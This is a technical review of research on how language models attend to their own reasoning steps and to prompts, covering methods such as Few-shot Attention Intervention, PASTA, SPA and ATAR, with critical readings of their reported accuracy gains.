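Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Effective and Efficient LLM Reasoning*, studied the model's own steps. They selected problems with eight or nine steps from CLUTRR, a dataset with annotated solutions. Llama3-8B was less accurate when a step in the annotated solution depended on one further back. This fits the idea that models struggle to retrieve distant steps, although problems with such long-range links may also be harder for other reasons.

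Their method lets the model propose several next steps and keeps the most promising ones. To find neglected earlier steps, it extracts the conclusion $c_j$ of each step $s_j$ and compares it with the steps written since:

$$\mathrm{InfoGain}(s_j) = 1 - \max_{j<m<t} \mathrm{Sim}(c_j, s_m)$$

*Sim* measures overlap in three-word sequences, and *t* is the step being considered. If no later step has repeated much of step *j*'s conclusion, the score is high and the method treats step *j* as underused. The immediately preceding step always counts as underused. The method then gives each proposed step a bonus for its attention to the underused steps and adds that bonus to the log-probability of the solution so far. A separate rule rejects steps whose conclusions mostly repeat earlier ones.

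| Method, with Llama3.2-3B | FOLIO (204 logic problems) | MMLU-Pro (280 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Search by probability alone | 41.2% | 30.4% |
| Also reject repetition | 45.1% | 32.1% |
| Also reward attention to underused steps | 46.6% | 33.6% |
| Also prompt the model to name its premises | 52.0% | 33.9% |

The attention bonus accounts for three more correct answers on FOLIO and four on MMLU-Pro, too few to rule out chance. On FOLIO, rejecting repetition added eight, and asking the model to begin each step with phrases such as "From Step-1 and Step-2" added eleven. That instruction makes the model refer to earlier steps in its text, which may help more than selecting for attention. But when used without the search, it lowered the FOLIO score of the R1-distilled Llama model from 61.8 to 53.9 percent, apparently because the model struggled to follow the format.

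The search gave that distilled model larger gains. On ProofWriter, another set of logic problems, accuracy rose from 48.7 to 66.5 percent as the average output shrank from 1,861 to 1,023 tokens. But outputs were limited to 2,048 tokens, so many ordinary traces were probably cut off before stating an answer, and some of the gain may come from finishing within the limit.

Wang and colleagues also found that models give more attention to the steps that an annotated solution draws on than to other steps, which supports using attention as a rough guide to which steps a model is using. However, their search never changes the attention weights, and a step can be useful even if its conclusion is never repeated. The results are weak evidence that models under-use their earlier reasoning, and the part of the method that addresses this most directly has the smallest measured effect.

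### Attention in reasoning that loops

Some traces fail by repeating themselves until they reach the token limit. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks attention in five models during normal answers, useful reflection, excessive reflection and persistent loops. It reports that attention gradually shifts toward recent output in looping traces but stays focused on the prompt during excessive reflection. The direction of these shifts is uncertain because the text defines the main measure as the share of attention on the prompt, while the formula sums the weights on generated tokens.

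Their intervention compares a trace with normal ones of similar length. If the prompt currently gets a share *M* of the attention and would normally get *α*, it rescales the weights in selected layers:

$$a'_j = \begin{cases} a_j\,\dfrac{\alpha}{M} & j \text{ in the prompt} \\[8pt] a_j\,\dfrac{1-\alpha}{1-M}\,\gamma_j & j \text{ in the output} \end{cases}$$

If the prompt gets 10 percent of the attention and would normally get 20, its weights double and the output's total falls by about a ninth. The factor $\gamma_j$ shifts attention within the output away from words that receive a larger share there than in the prompt.

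On inputs designed to cause loops, the intervention reduced the average loop rate from 37.0 to 27.2 percent. Average accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 67.5 to 71.5 percent, though it fell slightly for one model. The attention pattern therefore seems to help sustain loops. But the intervention changes both the prompt's share of attention and how attention is distributed within the output, so the result can't be attributed to renewed use of the prompt alone. The intervention also reduces attention to parts of the model's own reasoning, so the result is poor evidence that the reasoning needed more attention.

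The timing also suggests that an unusual attention pattern can precede obvious failure. In traces that ended in loops on problems with a missing premise, a classifier based on attention and length put the probability of uncontrolled reasoning above 0.5 after about 450 tokens on average, whereas visible repetition began after about 4,400. However, this comparison included only traces that looped, and the classifier may partly have recognized the type of problem.

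### What the answer takes from the reasoning

Some models do give their reasoning a substantial share of attention when they answer. In a 2025 study of distilled R1 models, Zhang and colleagues measured how the attention of answer tokens was distributed across the parts of 100 traces per model and dataset. The answer's own earlier tokens received the most attention, but the reasoning received more than the question did. The question was short and further away, so its smaller share doesn't mean it was less important to the answer.

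Averages can exaggerate the role of a long reasoning segment, because some heads in early layers spread their attention almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions, so the longest segment gets the most. But the heads with the highest attention to reasoning were mostly in the middle layers. As the model wrote its answer, their attention moved through the reasoning from the start of a solution toward its end. It often stopped near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had turned to checking or another approach. Sometimes a head's attention moved through two or more solutions in parallel.

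These heads overlapped little with known retrieval heads or with induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. Their regular movement is hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally don't use their reasoning when they answer. It is evidence against low attention to the reasoning, but only indirect evidence against low reliance on it.

The patching experiment directly tested whether the answer relies on the reasoning, and changing a reasoning token's internal vector shifted the preferred answer. But that token was in a phrase near the end of the reasoning that already stated a conclusion. The effect was larger when this phrase used the same formatting as the final answer, probably because that made it easier to copy. The experiment shows that the answer relies on the stated conclusion, but it doesn't rule out that step 3 of a 50-step solution has too little effect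 on step 20.

The models were less accurate without their thinking segments, so the reasoning was useful. But the accuracy that remained does not measure how much reasoning the models ignored, because the prompt still asked them to reason step by step and they could do some of that in the answer.

### Removing redundant reasoning

If models under-use valuable reasoning, deleting the text they attend to least might seem harmless but would remove reasoning they could have used better. If that text is mostly useless, deleting it could help. *Think Clearly* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pruning reasoning traces as the models wrote them.

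For the Qwen models, the procedure runs every 200 tokens. It inserts an instruction to stop thinking and summarize, followed by the end-of-thinking marker. It scores each earlier token by the attention it receives from this marker, and each step by the average score of its tokens. It then deletes the keys and values of low-scoring tokens, starting with the lowest-scoring steps, removes the instruction, and lets the model continue.

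| R1-distilled model | Average over six math benchmarks | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, full context | 57.9% | 36.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 7B, pruned | 63.4% | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama 8B, full context | 52.6% | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| Llama 8B, pruned | 55.9% | 33.3% | 23.3% |

Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a few more correct answers can make the gains look large. The Qwen model solved three more problems on the 2024 test and four more on the 2025 test, and a single run with this many problems has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. Removing almost anything can also change a model's reasoning, sometimes for the better. Random pruning raised the 2025 score from 23.3 to 33.3 percent and left the 2024 score unchanged.

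The average cache shrank by only about 3 percent for the Qwen model, so these experiments kept most of the reasoning. Heavier pruning lowered accuracy. A 1.5B model scored 42.6 percent on MATH-500 with its full context, 40.2 percent when the cache could hold half the usual amount, and 36.0 percent when it could hold a quarter. At a quarter, the system was evidently removing text that still mattered.

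Pruning, like blocking, raises the attention weights of the remaining text. If the deleted tokens had 5 percent of a head's attention, the other weights grow by only about 5 percent, so redistribution in a single head would probably have little effect. Choi and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to fewer distractions. Their results show that low attention is sometimes appropriate, but a model can be distracted by one old step while giving too little attention to another that would help.

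Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *FROST*, trained models to write less reasoning in the first place. They replaced the softmax with

$$\mathrm{Softmax}_1(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

and fine-tuned three models on math solutions. Output shrank by 69.7 percent on average, while accuracy rose by 7.0 percentage points for Phi-4-Reasoning, 2.5 for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.2 for Magistral-Small. The reported gain of 26.7 percent is an average of relative improvements.

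The new function multiplies all the weights in a row by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The formula alone therefore doesn't remove weakly attended steps while preserving strongly attended ones, as Luo and colleagues argue the function does. In the four-token example from the earlier sections, with logits of 3, 1, 0 and 2, every weight falls by about 3 percent. If all four logits were lower by 6, the weights would add up to only 0.07. The function thus lets a head with nothing to retrieve produce almost no output instead of placing its surplus weight on an attention sink. The formal argument in *FROST* assumes that the weights add up to 1 and don't change when all logits rise equally, but neither is true of this function.

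The new function still mattered after training. Fine-tuning Phi-4-Reasoning on the same data with the ordinary softmax lowered average accuracy from 44.7 to 42.3 percent and left outputs at about 1,600 tokens. Fine-tuning with the new function raised accuracy to 51.7 percent and shortened outputs to 450 tokens. Training must have usefully changed the logits or how the model writes.

The untrained models were a weak baseline, however. Phi-4-Reasoning solved only 6.7 percent of AIME 2024 problems with about 1,000 tokens each, whereas a competing fine-tuning method reached 33.3 percent using about 6,100. The results show that models can learn to solve many problems with much less text, but not whether the original models made good use of the text they wrote.

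### Whether old steps should be cleared

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, argue that old reasoning can hurt later reasoning. They put several unrelated AIME problems in one prompt, asked the model to solve them in order, and scored only the last. Open-weight models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters became less accurate on the final problem as more problems came before it. Leading closed models were more resistant to this decline.

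They attribute the decline to earlier problems drawing attention away from the current one. To examine this, they add up the attention from the last problem's tokens to the instructions, to the earlier problems and their solutions, and to the last problem itself. This can show that old text attracts attention, but not that this attention causes the errors. The model can also see from the start that it has several problems to solve, so it may put less effort into each. Having the model solve only the final problem, with a similar amount of unrelated text in its context, would help separate these explanations.

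Golikov and colleagues propose that future models clear their working context at intervals or hand parts of a task to separate agents. Clearing the context between unrelated problems loses nothing useful, since the first solution cannot help with the second. Within a single problem, however, an early result may become important again much later, so the system would have to identify which steps to keep or carry their results forward in a short summary.

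This is compatible with under-use. Suppose an early step contains a needed number and 20 later steps explore a failed approach. The model could give the failed approach too much attention and the number too little. Removing the failed approach or increasing attention to the number would help correct this imbalance, but increasing attention to all earlier reasoning might make it worse.

### Editing the written reasoning

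Researchers can also test how much a model relies on its chain of thought by changing the text, which requires no access to attention weights. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with models that predate today's reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues list the four manipulations used in that study as early answering, introducing errors, paraphrasing and adding filler tokens.

Early answering cuts the chain of thought short and prompts the model for an answer. If that answer matches the one it gives after the full chain, the remaining text did not change it. Inserting an error tests whether the answer follows a false step. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording matters, and filler tests whether the model benefits from extra tokens without useful content.

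Lanham and colleagues wanted to measure faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, but their tests more directly measure reliance on that reasoning. If the answer stays the same when the chain is cut short, the model may have ignored the rest, or it may have already finished the solution and used the rest as a check. A check that finds no error has little visible effect, but checking may still help on other problems.

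More recent experiments apply such edits to long reasoning traces. Von Recum and colleagues, and separately Aravindan and Kejriwal, inserted errors or other changes into the chain of thought. Golikov and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such changes can still derail reasoning. When a change derails the reasoning, the model must have used the altered text, but the result is harder to interpret when it doesn't.

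Suppose a model is solving a problem about a train that travels 240 kilometers at 60 kilometers an hour, and a researcher changes "4 hours" to "5 hours" in step 3 of its reasoning. If the final answer still uses 4, the model may have paid no attention to step 3 and worked out the time from the question, or it may have read the false number, checked it against the speed and distance, and corrected it. The accuracy score is the same in both cases, although the model made careful use of its own reasoning only in the second.

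A visible correction, such as "wait, that should be 4", is good evidence of checking. Its absence proves little, because the model may correct the number without saying so. Other measurements can help distinguish the two cases:

| Test | Expected if the model neglects the step | Expected if the model checks the step |
|---|---|---|
| Compare predictions just after the true and false versions | Almost no difference | The false version makes a correction or recalculation more likely |
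| Block later attention to the false step | Little changes | The correction or recalculation becomes less likely |
| Change a value that nothing else in the context determines | Later steps do not follow the new value | Later steps use the new value |

The last test works because the model cannot recognize the new value as false. In the train problem, the travel time is a poor choice because the question determines it. A randomly chosen label or code would be better, as long as it appears only once and a later step needs it.

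A large effect from an edit isn't necessarily good either. A model that uses the false 5 hours relies heavily on step 3 and gets the wrong answer. It should use the 4 hours when that figure is correct and discard the 5 hours when the question contradicts it. An intervention that only makes later tokens follow earlier text could raise measured reliance while making errors harder to correct.

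## Suppressing distracting tokens in worked examples

An intervention can also help a model by weakening the influence of earlier text. Few-shot Attention Intervention (FAI), which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for the worked examples in a user's prompt, not for the model's own reasoning. It is meant to preserve each example's overall meaning by removing attention to isolated tokens within it, such as a number that matters only in that example's problem.

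### How an example misleads a model

In few-shot prompting, the user shows the model one or more solved problems before asking a new question. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a problem about Mary, who has 6 jars of sprinkles. Each jar decorates 8 cupcakes and each pan holds 12, so she needs 4 pans. The model answered 5 with no example, but correctly answered 4 when shown a solved problem about the parts of a bicycle. When shown a different solved problem, about saving for a bicycle, that mentioned jars holding 160 quarters each, the model calculated that Mary had 6 × 160 = 960 sprinkles and answered 10.

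The worked example's solution needs the 160, so deleting it from the prompt would break the example. The researchers therefore changed the model's attention and left the text unchanged.

With 45 different worked examples, used one at a time, the model's accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems averaged 67.7 percent, and the best and worst examples were only 4 points apart. But for 85 percent of the problems, whether the model found the right answer depended on the example. It solved 146 of the other problems with every example and 52 with none. Random sampling can't explain the variation, because the model always chose the most likely token.

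Even correct examples can lower a model's accuracy. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) altered the inputs of examples while preserving the task. This consistently lowered accuracy on a sentiment classification test, sometimes below the level with no examples. The drop tended to be larger for smaller models and harder tasks.

### What the saliency maps showed

Yan and colleagues computed saliency at every output step, using the attention-times-gradient score described earlier. When the model wrote "160" instead of "8" in the sprinkle problem, the "160" in the example strongly influenced the prediction in layer 15. No other token had passed the example's "160" a noticeable amount of information in the first 14 layers, so it presumably still carried mostly its own meaning.

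A second wrong answer showed the same pattern with the marker "<<", which GSM8K's solutions place before each calculation. The model wrote a minus sign where it needed a plus, though the marker's meaning doesn't explain the error. In two correct answers, the influential tokens gathered information from their surroundings in layers 7 and 8, then affected the prediction in layers 29 and 30. For each case, the researchers chose a layer where the pattern was pronounced, so these maps can't show how common the pattern is.

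They therefore inspected 180 errors from a set of 347 problems that the model solved with more than 90 percent of the examples. They paired each problem with an example that made the model fail. They sorted the errors into four types and used saliency maps to examine ten of each type closely.

| Type of error | Number among the 180 | Errors where isolated tokens influenced the mistake |
|---|---|---|
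| Copying information from the example | 17 | 10 of 10 |
| Miscalculating | 41 | 17 of 20, together with the next type |
| Taking a wrong reasoning step | 57 | (included above) |
| Repeating output | 65 | About 2 of 10 |

From this, Yan and colleagues estimated that distraction caused about 60 percent of the errors. Applying the rates in the table to all 180 errors gives a similar figure of 63 percent, or about 113 errors (17 + 0.85 × 98 + 0.2 × 65). The estimate covers only failures on problems that the model usually solves, so it is weak evidence about the model's errors in general. It also depends on the researchers' reading of 40 sets of maps, and they did not test whether blocking the suspect tokens would have corrected each answer.

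In some of these errors, the model solved the problem correctly before the worked examples interfered with its output. In the case illustrating copying, it worked out that four schools had sent 48 people, then added the example's closing sentence about two authors who needed 39 months to write their books. In the case illustrating repetition, it found the answer, 100 barrels of wine, then kept alternating it with "205 mph", the answer to the example.

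### A cheaper test for isolated tokens

FAI replaces saliency with attention weights, which the model computes anyway. For each token *i* in an example, it takes the weight that the token gives to itself and averages this over the *H* heads of layer *ℓ*. The result is the aggregation coefficient:

$$\alpha_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{ii}^{(\ell,h)}, \qquad \text{block token } i \text{ if } \alpha_i^{(\ell)} > \frac{\lambda}{n_i}$$

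Here $n_i$ is the token's position within its own example, and *λ* is a constant, set to 1 in the experiments. Because the weights in a head add up to 1, a token that gives little weight to itself gives more to other tokens, and presumably gathers more information from them than a token with a high coefficient does.

For a token at position 50, the threshold is 1/50 = 0.02, the weight it would give itself if it spread its attention evenly over the first 50 tokens of the example. FAI treats the token as isolated and blocks it if its average self-attention is 0.08, but not if it is 0.01. Xu and colleagues, who use FAI as a baseline for reasoning models, print the threshold as *λ* times the position. This is probably a misprint, because with *λ* = 1 no attention weight could exceed that threshold, so FAI would never block anything.

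When FAI blocks a token, it sets the attention weight from the output token to that token to zero in every head of the layer. It never blocks the first token of the prompt, which serves as the attention sink. Other tokens in the example can still attend to the blocked one. In the sprinkle problem, the tokens of "800 quarters" can still attend to the 160, and the output token can attend to "800 quarters". The example's overall pattern can therefore still guide the answer, even though the output token can't attend directly to the isolated number.

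The paper is inconsistent about which layer FAI blocks tokens in. In the overview and diagram, FAI identifies tokens in one layer and blocks them in the next, whereas in the detailed description it blocks them in the same layer. The two versions differ only for tokens whose coefficient crosses the threshold between neighboring layers, but anyone reproducing the method would have to choose one.

The paper doesn't mention rescaling the remaining weights either. Rescaling would give the question and the model's own reasoning more attention than before, whereas without it FAI only removes a distraction.

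The coefficient is a rough measure of isolation for several reasons:

- It covers a single layer, although the aim is to find tokens that have gathered little *up to* that layer. A token that absorbed a whole sentence in layer 7 and attends mostly to itself in layer 20 would lose its link to the output in layer 20.
- Low self-attention doesn't prove that a token gathered anything, since an idle head may have put its weight on the attention sink.
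- The position count restarts with each example, but attention does not. With four examples of 160 tokens each, token 50 of the last one can attend to 530 tokens, so an even share would be about 0.002. The threshold is still 0.02, which makes FAI less likely to block tokens in later examples.

With a single GSM8K example, FAI blocked an average of 16 percent of tokens in Llama-3-8B (25 out of 161) and 27 percent in Mistral-7B. In Llama, the equals sign was the most commonly blocked token, accounting for 9 percent of all blocked tokens, and the calculation markers "<<" and ">>" made up another 12 percent. These markers are peculiar to GSM8K's training solutions, and it would be useful to compare FAI with simply deleting them from the examples and leaving attention unchanged.

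### How many more questions the models answered

In the main experiments, Yan and colleagues used four standard worked examples for each task. The largest gain they highlight is 5.91 percentage points, or 15 more correct answers, for Llama-3-8B on AQuA, a set of 254 algebra questions with five answer options each.

| Model | AQuA accuracy | Extra correct out of 254 | GSM8K accuracy | Extra correct out of 1,319 |
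|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 22.4% → 28.7% | 16 | 2.3% → 2.9% | 8 |
| GPT-Neo | 22.8% → 36.2% | 34 | 1.6% → 2.5% | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.9% → 46.9% | 15 | 70.3% → 71.2% | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 66.1% → 66.5% | 1 | 91.3% → 91.3% | 0 |

The paper doesn't report how many answers changed in each direction, which affects how convincing the 15 extra correct answers are. If FAI corrected 15 answers and spoiled none, the gain would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If it corrected 45 and spoiled 30, the net gain would be only about 1.7 standard errors.

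The two oldest models' gains on AQuA probably have little to do with reasoning. Random guessing would score 20 percent, and both models started close to that. GPT-Neo gained the most of any model but still solved under 3 percent of GSM8K's grade-school problems. Blocking may simply have changed which answer letter the model tended to choose.

The 70B model answered only one more AQuA question correctly, although it had previously gotten a third of the test wrong. Larger models may be less easily distracted, or the coefficient may be worse at finding the tokens that distract them. On four other tests, covering common sense, dates, sports and joining the last letters of words, the 8B model gained between 0.4 and 3.3 points and the 70B model between 0.4 and 1.3.

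A second set of experiments gives better evidence that the effect is real. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on GSM8K, using one, two, four or six examples chosen either at random or for their similarity to the question. FAI raised accuracy in 22 of the 24 combinations and left it unchanged in the other two. Each model gained between 1.5 and 1.8 points on average. A result this consistent would be surprising if FAI did nothing, although the combinations share the same test questions and so are not independent.

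Averaging the reported accuracies gives a gain of 1.9 points with similar examples and 1.4 with random ones (the paper's text gives 1.7 and 1.1). Yan and colleagues suggest that similar examples distract more, which is plausible because numbers and phrases from them fit the new question more easily. However, most of the difference comes from Mistral-7B, and Llama-2-13B gained slightly more with random examples.

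### Blocking a few tokens or the whole example

To test whether FAI specifically removes distraction, the researchers built two sets of problems from the 45 runs. The first contains the 146 problems that Llama-3-8B solved with every example. The second contains the 347 problems it nearly always solved, each paired with an example that had led it to a wrong answer. FAI clearly raised accuracy on the second set and hardly changed it on the first.

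As a control, they stopped the output from attending to any token in the example. This also greatly reduced the distraction, but accuracy on the 146 safe problems dropped substantially. The model also gave its reasoning before its answer much less often, so the examples evidently teach it to reason first. With FAI, it reasoned first about as often as before.

Almost any mild change would look good on these two sets, though. The 347 problems went wrong with one particular example, but a different example would have led to a correct answer more than nine times in ten, so a small random disturbance might fix many of them. The 146 problems had already been answered correctly with 45 different examples, so a small disturbance would be unlikely to spoil them. Blocking a random 16 percent of the example's tokens would show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right ones. Blocking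 the same number of tokens with *low* self-attention would also help.

The main results also lack a comparison with a prompt without examples. The control that blocks the whole example is not equivalent to such a prompt, because the question's tokens can still attend to the example and pass information from it to the output.

### Whether newer models need this

That comparison matters because worked examples have become less useful. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested several model families on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. Examples generally did not improve the reasoning of recent strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series, though they still helped some weaker or older ones, including Llama-2-7B. Much of their apparent benefit came from grading, because common evaluation programs took the last number in a response as the answer and the examples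 led models to put the answer there. In most settings, replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" did little harm, which suggests that the models made little use of the content.

Some recent models don't ignore worked examples and so can be distracted by them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, gave three models of roughly 8 billion parameters three solved problems before questions from MATH-500. The accuracy of Ministral-3-8B fell from 87.5 to 68.1 percent and that of Qwen3-8B from 83.2 to 79.8, while Gemma 4 improved from 67.7 to 77.9. When the examples were longer and chosen for similarity to the question, Ministral's accuracy fell to 26.5 percent. Using fewer of these examples, so that the prompt was no longer than with the original examples, brought it back to about 68 percent. Ministral sometimes answered one of the example questions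 instead of the one it was given.

*From Harm to Help* (2025) reports a related problem in reasoning models. When an example and a question share much of their wording, the models often treat them as equivalent and copy the example's intermediate steps or even its conclusion. This confusion may involve far more than a few isolated tokens, so FAI might not prevent it. Leaving out the examples would prevent it and require no extra computation.

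### What changed between the map and the method

Yan and colleagues used saliency to find a pattern, but looking for it this way during generation would take too much computation, so FAI uses attention weights instead. To justify the substitution, they compared saliency and attention maps for a few right and wrong answers and found them very similar once they had set the first token's attention to zero. In several cases they checked, FAI had blocked the token that a saliency map identified as responsible for an error. They did not report how many of the other blocked tokens had any influence.

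The saliency maps identified tokens that had gathered little information and strongly affected the prediction. The self-attention test, which takes less compute, checks only whether a token has gathered little information.

FAI can't take the new question into account either. The examples come first in the prompt, so the causal mask keeps their self-attention, and therefore the list of blocked tokens, the same whatever the user asks next. A system could compute the list once and reuse it, so FAI takes very little compute. But FAI can only treat the 160 as a risk for every question and every word of the answer, while a saliency map can show that it disrupted the sprinkle problem at one particular word.

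This limitation would matter more if someone applied the same rule to a model's own reasoning. In the train problem, the "4" in step 3 may also attend mostly to itself, and the model needs to copy it into the summary. A rule that blocks isolated numbers could remove information the model should keep using.

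## Steering attention to the question, the rules or the current plan

FAI reduces a model's attention to text that might distract it, while other methods increase attention to text it should keep using. These methods require choosing what to emphasize, when, and how strongly. The question is an obvious candidate because it stays relevant throughout a solution. A single rule or the current line of a plan may matter for only a few sentences, so the emphasis has to move as the model writes. It also has to be strong enough to have an effect without drawing attention away from other text the model needs.

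### PASTA and its selected heads

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, which lets a user highlight part of a prompt, much as a writer uses bold type. For a set *G* of highlighted tokens, it changes the attention weights in chosen heads:

$$a'_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij}/C_i & j \in G \\[4pt] \alpha\,a_{ij}/C_i & j \notin G \end{cases} \qquad C_i = \sum_{j\in G} a_{ij} + \alpha\sum_{j\notin G} a_{ij}$$

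The constant *α* is 0.01, so the method is equivalent to adding about 4.6 to the attention logit of every highlighted token. In the four-token example from the earlier sections, highlighting the "4" raises its weight from 3 to 77 percent and lowers the attention sink's weight from 64 to 15 percent. A head that had nothing to retrieve can therefore no longer keep most of its attention on the sink, and it copies the highlighted token whether or not that token is useful.

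This may be one reason steering every head made LLaMA-7B worse at a formatting task than no steering. PASTA therefore steers only heads that have proved useful. To find them, Qingru Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 training examples from each of several tasks, steered one head at a time, and kept the heads that ranked near the top on every task. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so profiling it on four tasks takes about 4 million runs, but this only has to be done once per model. Steering 50 to 100 heads worked best.

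The tasks tested whether models followed an instruction or noticed a key sentence. LLaMA-7B averaged 67.3 percent without steering and 73.5 percent with worked examples. With PASTA, it averaged 85.9 percent when the attention heads were chosen using other tasks, and 95.5 percent when the task under test was also used to choose them.

Too much emphasis on an instruction can make answers less accurate, as it did with the older GPT-J model. The model had to read a short biography and return the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. Highlighting the instruction raised the share of outputs that were valid JSON from 28.8 to 91.5 percent but lowered the share with the correct occupation from 25.1 to 18.6 percent. The model seems to have followed the formatting instruction more closely but made less use of the biography.

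None of these tasks needed a long chain of reasoning, and both models predate today's reasoning models. PASTA matters here mainly because later methods used it directly or borrowed its idea of steering selected heads.

### Changing output scores instead of attention

Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, also wanted to counter attention dilution, which they observed in models writing code. They considered editing attention weights brittle and slow, so their method, Selective Prompt Anchoring (SPA), instead adjusts the output logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token.

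For each new token, SPA runs the model on the full text *x* and on a copy $x_{\text{mask}}$ in which neutral filler tokens replace the emphasized text. It then combines the two sets of output logits *f*:

$$F(\omega) = \omega f(x) + (1-\omega)f(x_{\text{mask}}) = f(x) + (\omega-1)\big[f(x)-f(x_{\text{mask}})\big]$$

The difference in brackets is what the emphasized text contributes to each possible next token. Setting *ω* to 1 leaves the model unchanged, and a higher value amplifies that contribution.

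In one case, CodeLlama had to write code about uppercase vowels but overlooked the word "uppercase". Suppose its logits are 2.0 for "AEIOU" and 2.2 for "aeiou", and masking the instruction changes them to 0.5 and 2.1. The instruction contributes 1.5 to the uppercase version and 0.1 to the lowercase one. With *ω* = 1.25, SPA adds a quarter of each contribution to the original logits, which gives 2.375 and 2.225 and makes the uppercase version more likely.

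A gain from SPA doesn't show that a model attended to anything differently, although Tian and Zhang describe the method as attention steering. SPA amplifies the effect the instruction already had on the prediction, including any part that reached it indirectly through the internal vectors of later tokens. If the instruction had no effect, the difference would be zero and SPA would do nothing. SPA also assumes that the straight line through the two measured points, at *ω* = 0 and *ω* = 1, holds beyond them.

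The best strength ranged from 1.05 to 1.60 across models and datasets, and accuracy fell when *ω* was too high. A value tuned on one model transferred poorly to others. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, and its extended version, tuning for each model raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while using a strength tuned on another model lowered it by 0.3 points.

The gain also depended on which text was emphasized. Emphasizing the plain-language description of a HumanEval task added 5.5 points on average, compared with 4.8 for the whole prompt and 3.7 for only the words that human programmers had marked as important. Tian and Zhang suggest that the model needs different words at different moments, so a narrow fixed selection can distract it. Separators and other seemingly uninformative tokens may also carry useful signals.

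The largest reported gain was on HumanEval, where the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B rose from 75.6 to 88.5 percent. This version used SPA only after the model's first program had failed the benchmark's tests, so failed programs got a second attempt and correct ones were left unchanged. With SPA on for every task, the model reached 83.2 percent, and the average gain across six models was 4.7 points.

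SPA can also lower accuracy when it is used on every task. It helped most on the longest third of the HumanEval prompts, where accuracy rose by an average of 11.7 points. On the shortest third, two of the six models lost 1.8 points each, and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B lost 3.6 points on prompts of medium length. Each group contains only about 55 tasks, so a loss of 1.8 points is a single task. This fits the idea that emphasis helps when there is more text to lose track of, but the models also did worst on the long prompts without SPA, so they had more room to improve there.

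The benefit for mathematical reasoning was small. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.1 points on the GSM8K word problems, from a baseline of 76.5 percent, but 9.8 points on the HumanEval coding benchmark.

### ATAR and the current plan step

A reasoning method needs to shift its emphasis without a person specifying what matters at each step. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Tian and Zhang, 2025) presents ATAR, first posted as Self-Anchor, which does this by having the model write its own plan. Two of the three researchers also developed SPA.

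The prompt asks for a JSON solution in which each entry pairs a plan step with the reasoning that carries it out. The model writes each step immediately before carrying it out, instead of writing the whole plan first. The fixed format also lets software find the current plan step.

Let *Q* be the question, $H_0$ the full prompt including the question, and $\tau_{t-1}$ everything the model has written before step *t*. With ⊕ for joining text, the plan step $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ are

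$$s_t = f\big(H_0 \oplus \tau_{t-1},\ \{Q\}\big), \qquad a_t = f\big(H_0 \oplus \tau_{t-1} \oplus s_t,\ \{Q, s_t\}\big)$$

The braces contain the emphasized text. ATAR emphasizes the question while the model plans, and both the question and the current plan step while the model acts.

ATAR can keep a model on task, but it isn't designed to preserve the results of earlier steps. Suppose the train problem also asks when the train arrives. The model might first plan to find the travel time, work out that it is 4 hours, and then plan to add this to the departure time. While the model does the addition, ATAR emphasizes the question and the plan to add, but not the earlier result of 4 hours, which the model needs just as much.

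Hongxiang Zhang and colleagues also tried emphasizing all earlier plan steps along with the current one. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 55.5 to 53.5 percent on AQuA, the set of algebra questions, and from 40.0 to 32.6 percent on T4D, which asks what someone should do given what the characters in a story believe. The T4D result was worse than the 35.3 percent scored using the plan without any steering. These variants emphasized the earlier instructions, not the results of carrying them out.

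### Setting the strength from confidence

ATAR increases the emphasis when the model is unsure of its next tokens. If the *m* tokens in step *j* have probabilities $p_{j,1}, \ldots, p_{j,m}$, the model's confidence is their harmonic mean, and the strength is a base value *ω* divided by that confidence:

$$\mathrm{conf}(P_j) = \frac{m}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} 1/p_{j,k}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\omega}{\mathrm{conf}(P_j)}$$

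For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the confidence is 3/(1.11 + 1.11 + 10), or about 0.25, so the strength is about four times the base value. An ordinary average would give 0.63 and raise the strength by only about 60 percent. The harmonic mean responds strongly to a single unlikely token, and Hongxiang Zhang and colleagues regard such a token as a useful warning that the model may be drifting.

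An unlikely token doesn't always indicate a problem, though. A model may give "so" a low probability because "therefore" and "thus" would work just as well. A single unlikely token also has less effect in a longer step. If 29 other tokens each have a probability of 0.9, one token at 0.1 raises the strength to only 1.4 times the base value.

The timing is harder to interpret. In the equations, the tokens of step *j* determine the strength for that step, but the model needs the strength before it writes them. An implementation could use the previous step's confidence, update the estimate as the current step grows, or write an unsteered draft first. These choices could behave quite differently. For example, using the previous step's confidence would strengthen the emphasis only after the model had written the uncertain text.

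The scale also matters because ATAR normally applies the emphasis through SPA. If the base value were 1.25 in SPA's formula, quadrupling it would give about 5, far above the range in which a fixed strength worked best. Quadrupling only the 0.25 above 1 would give an *ω* of about 2, still above that range.

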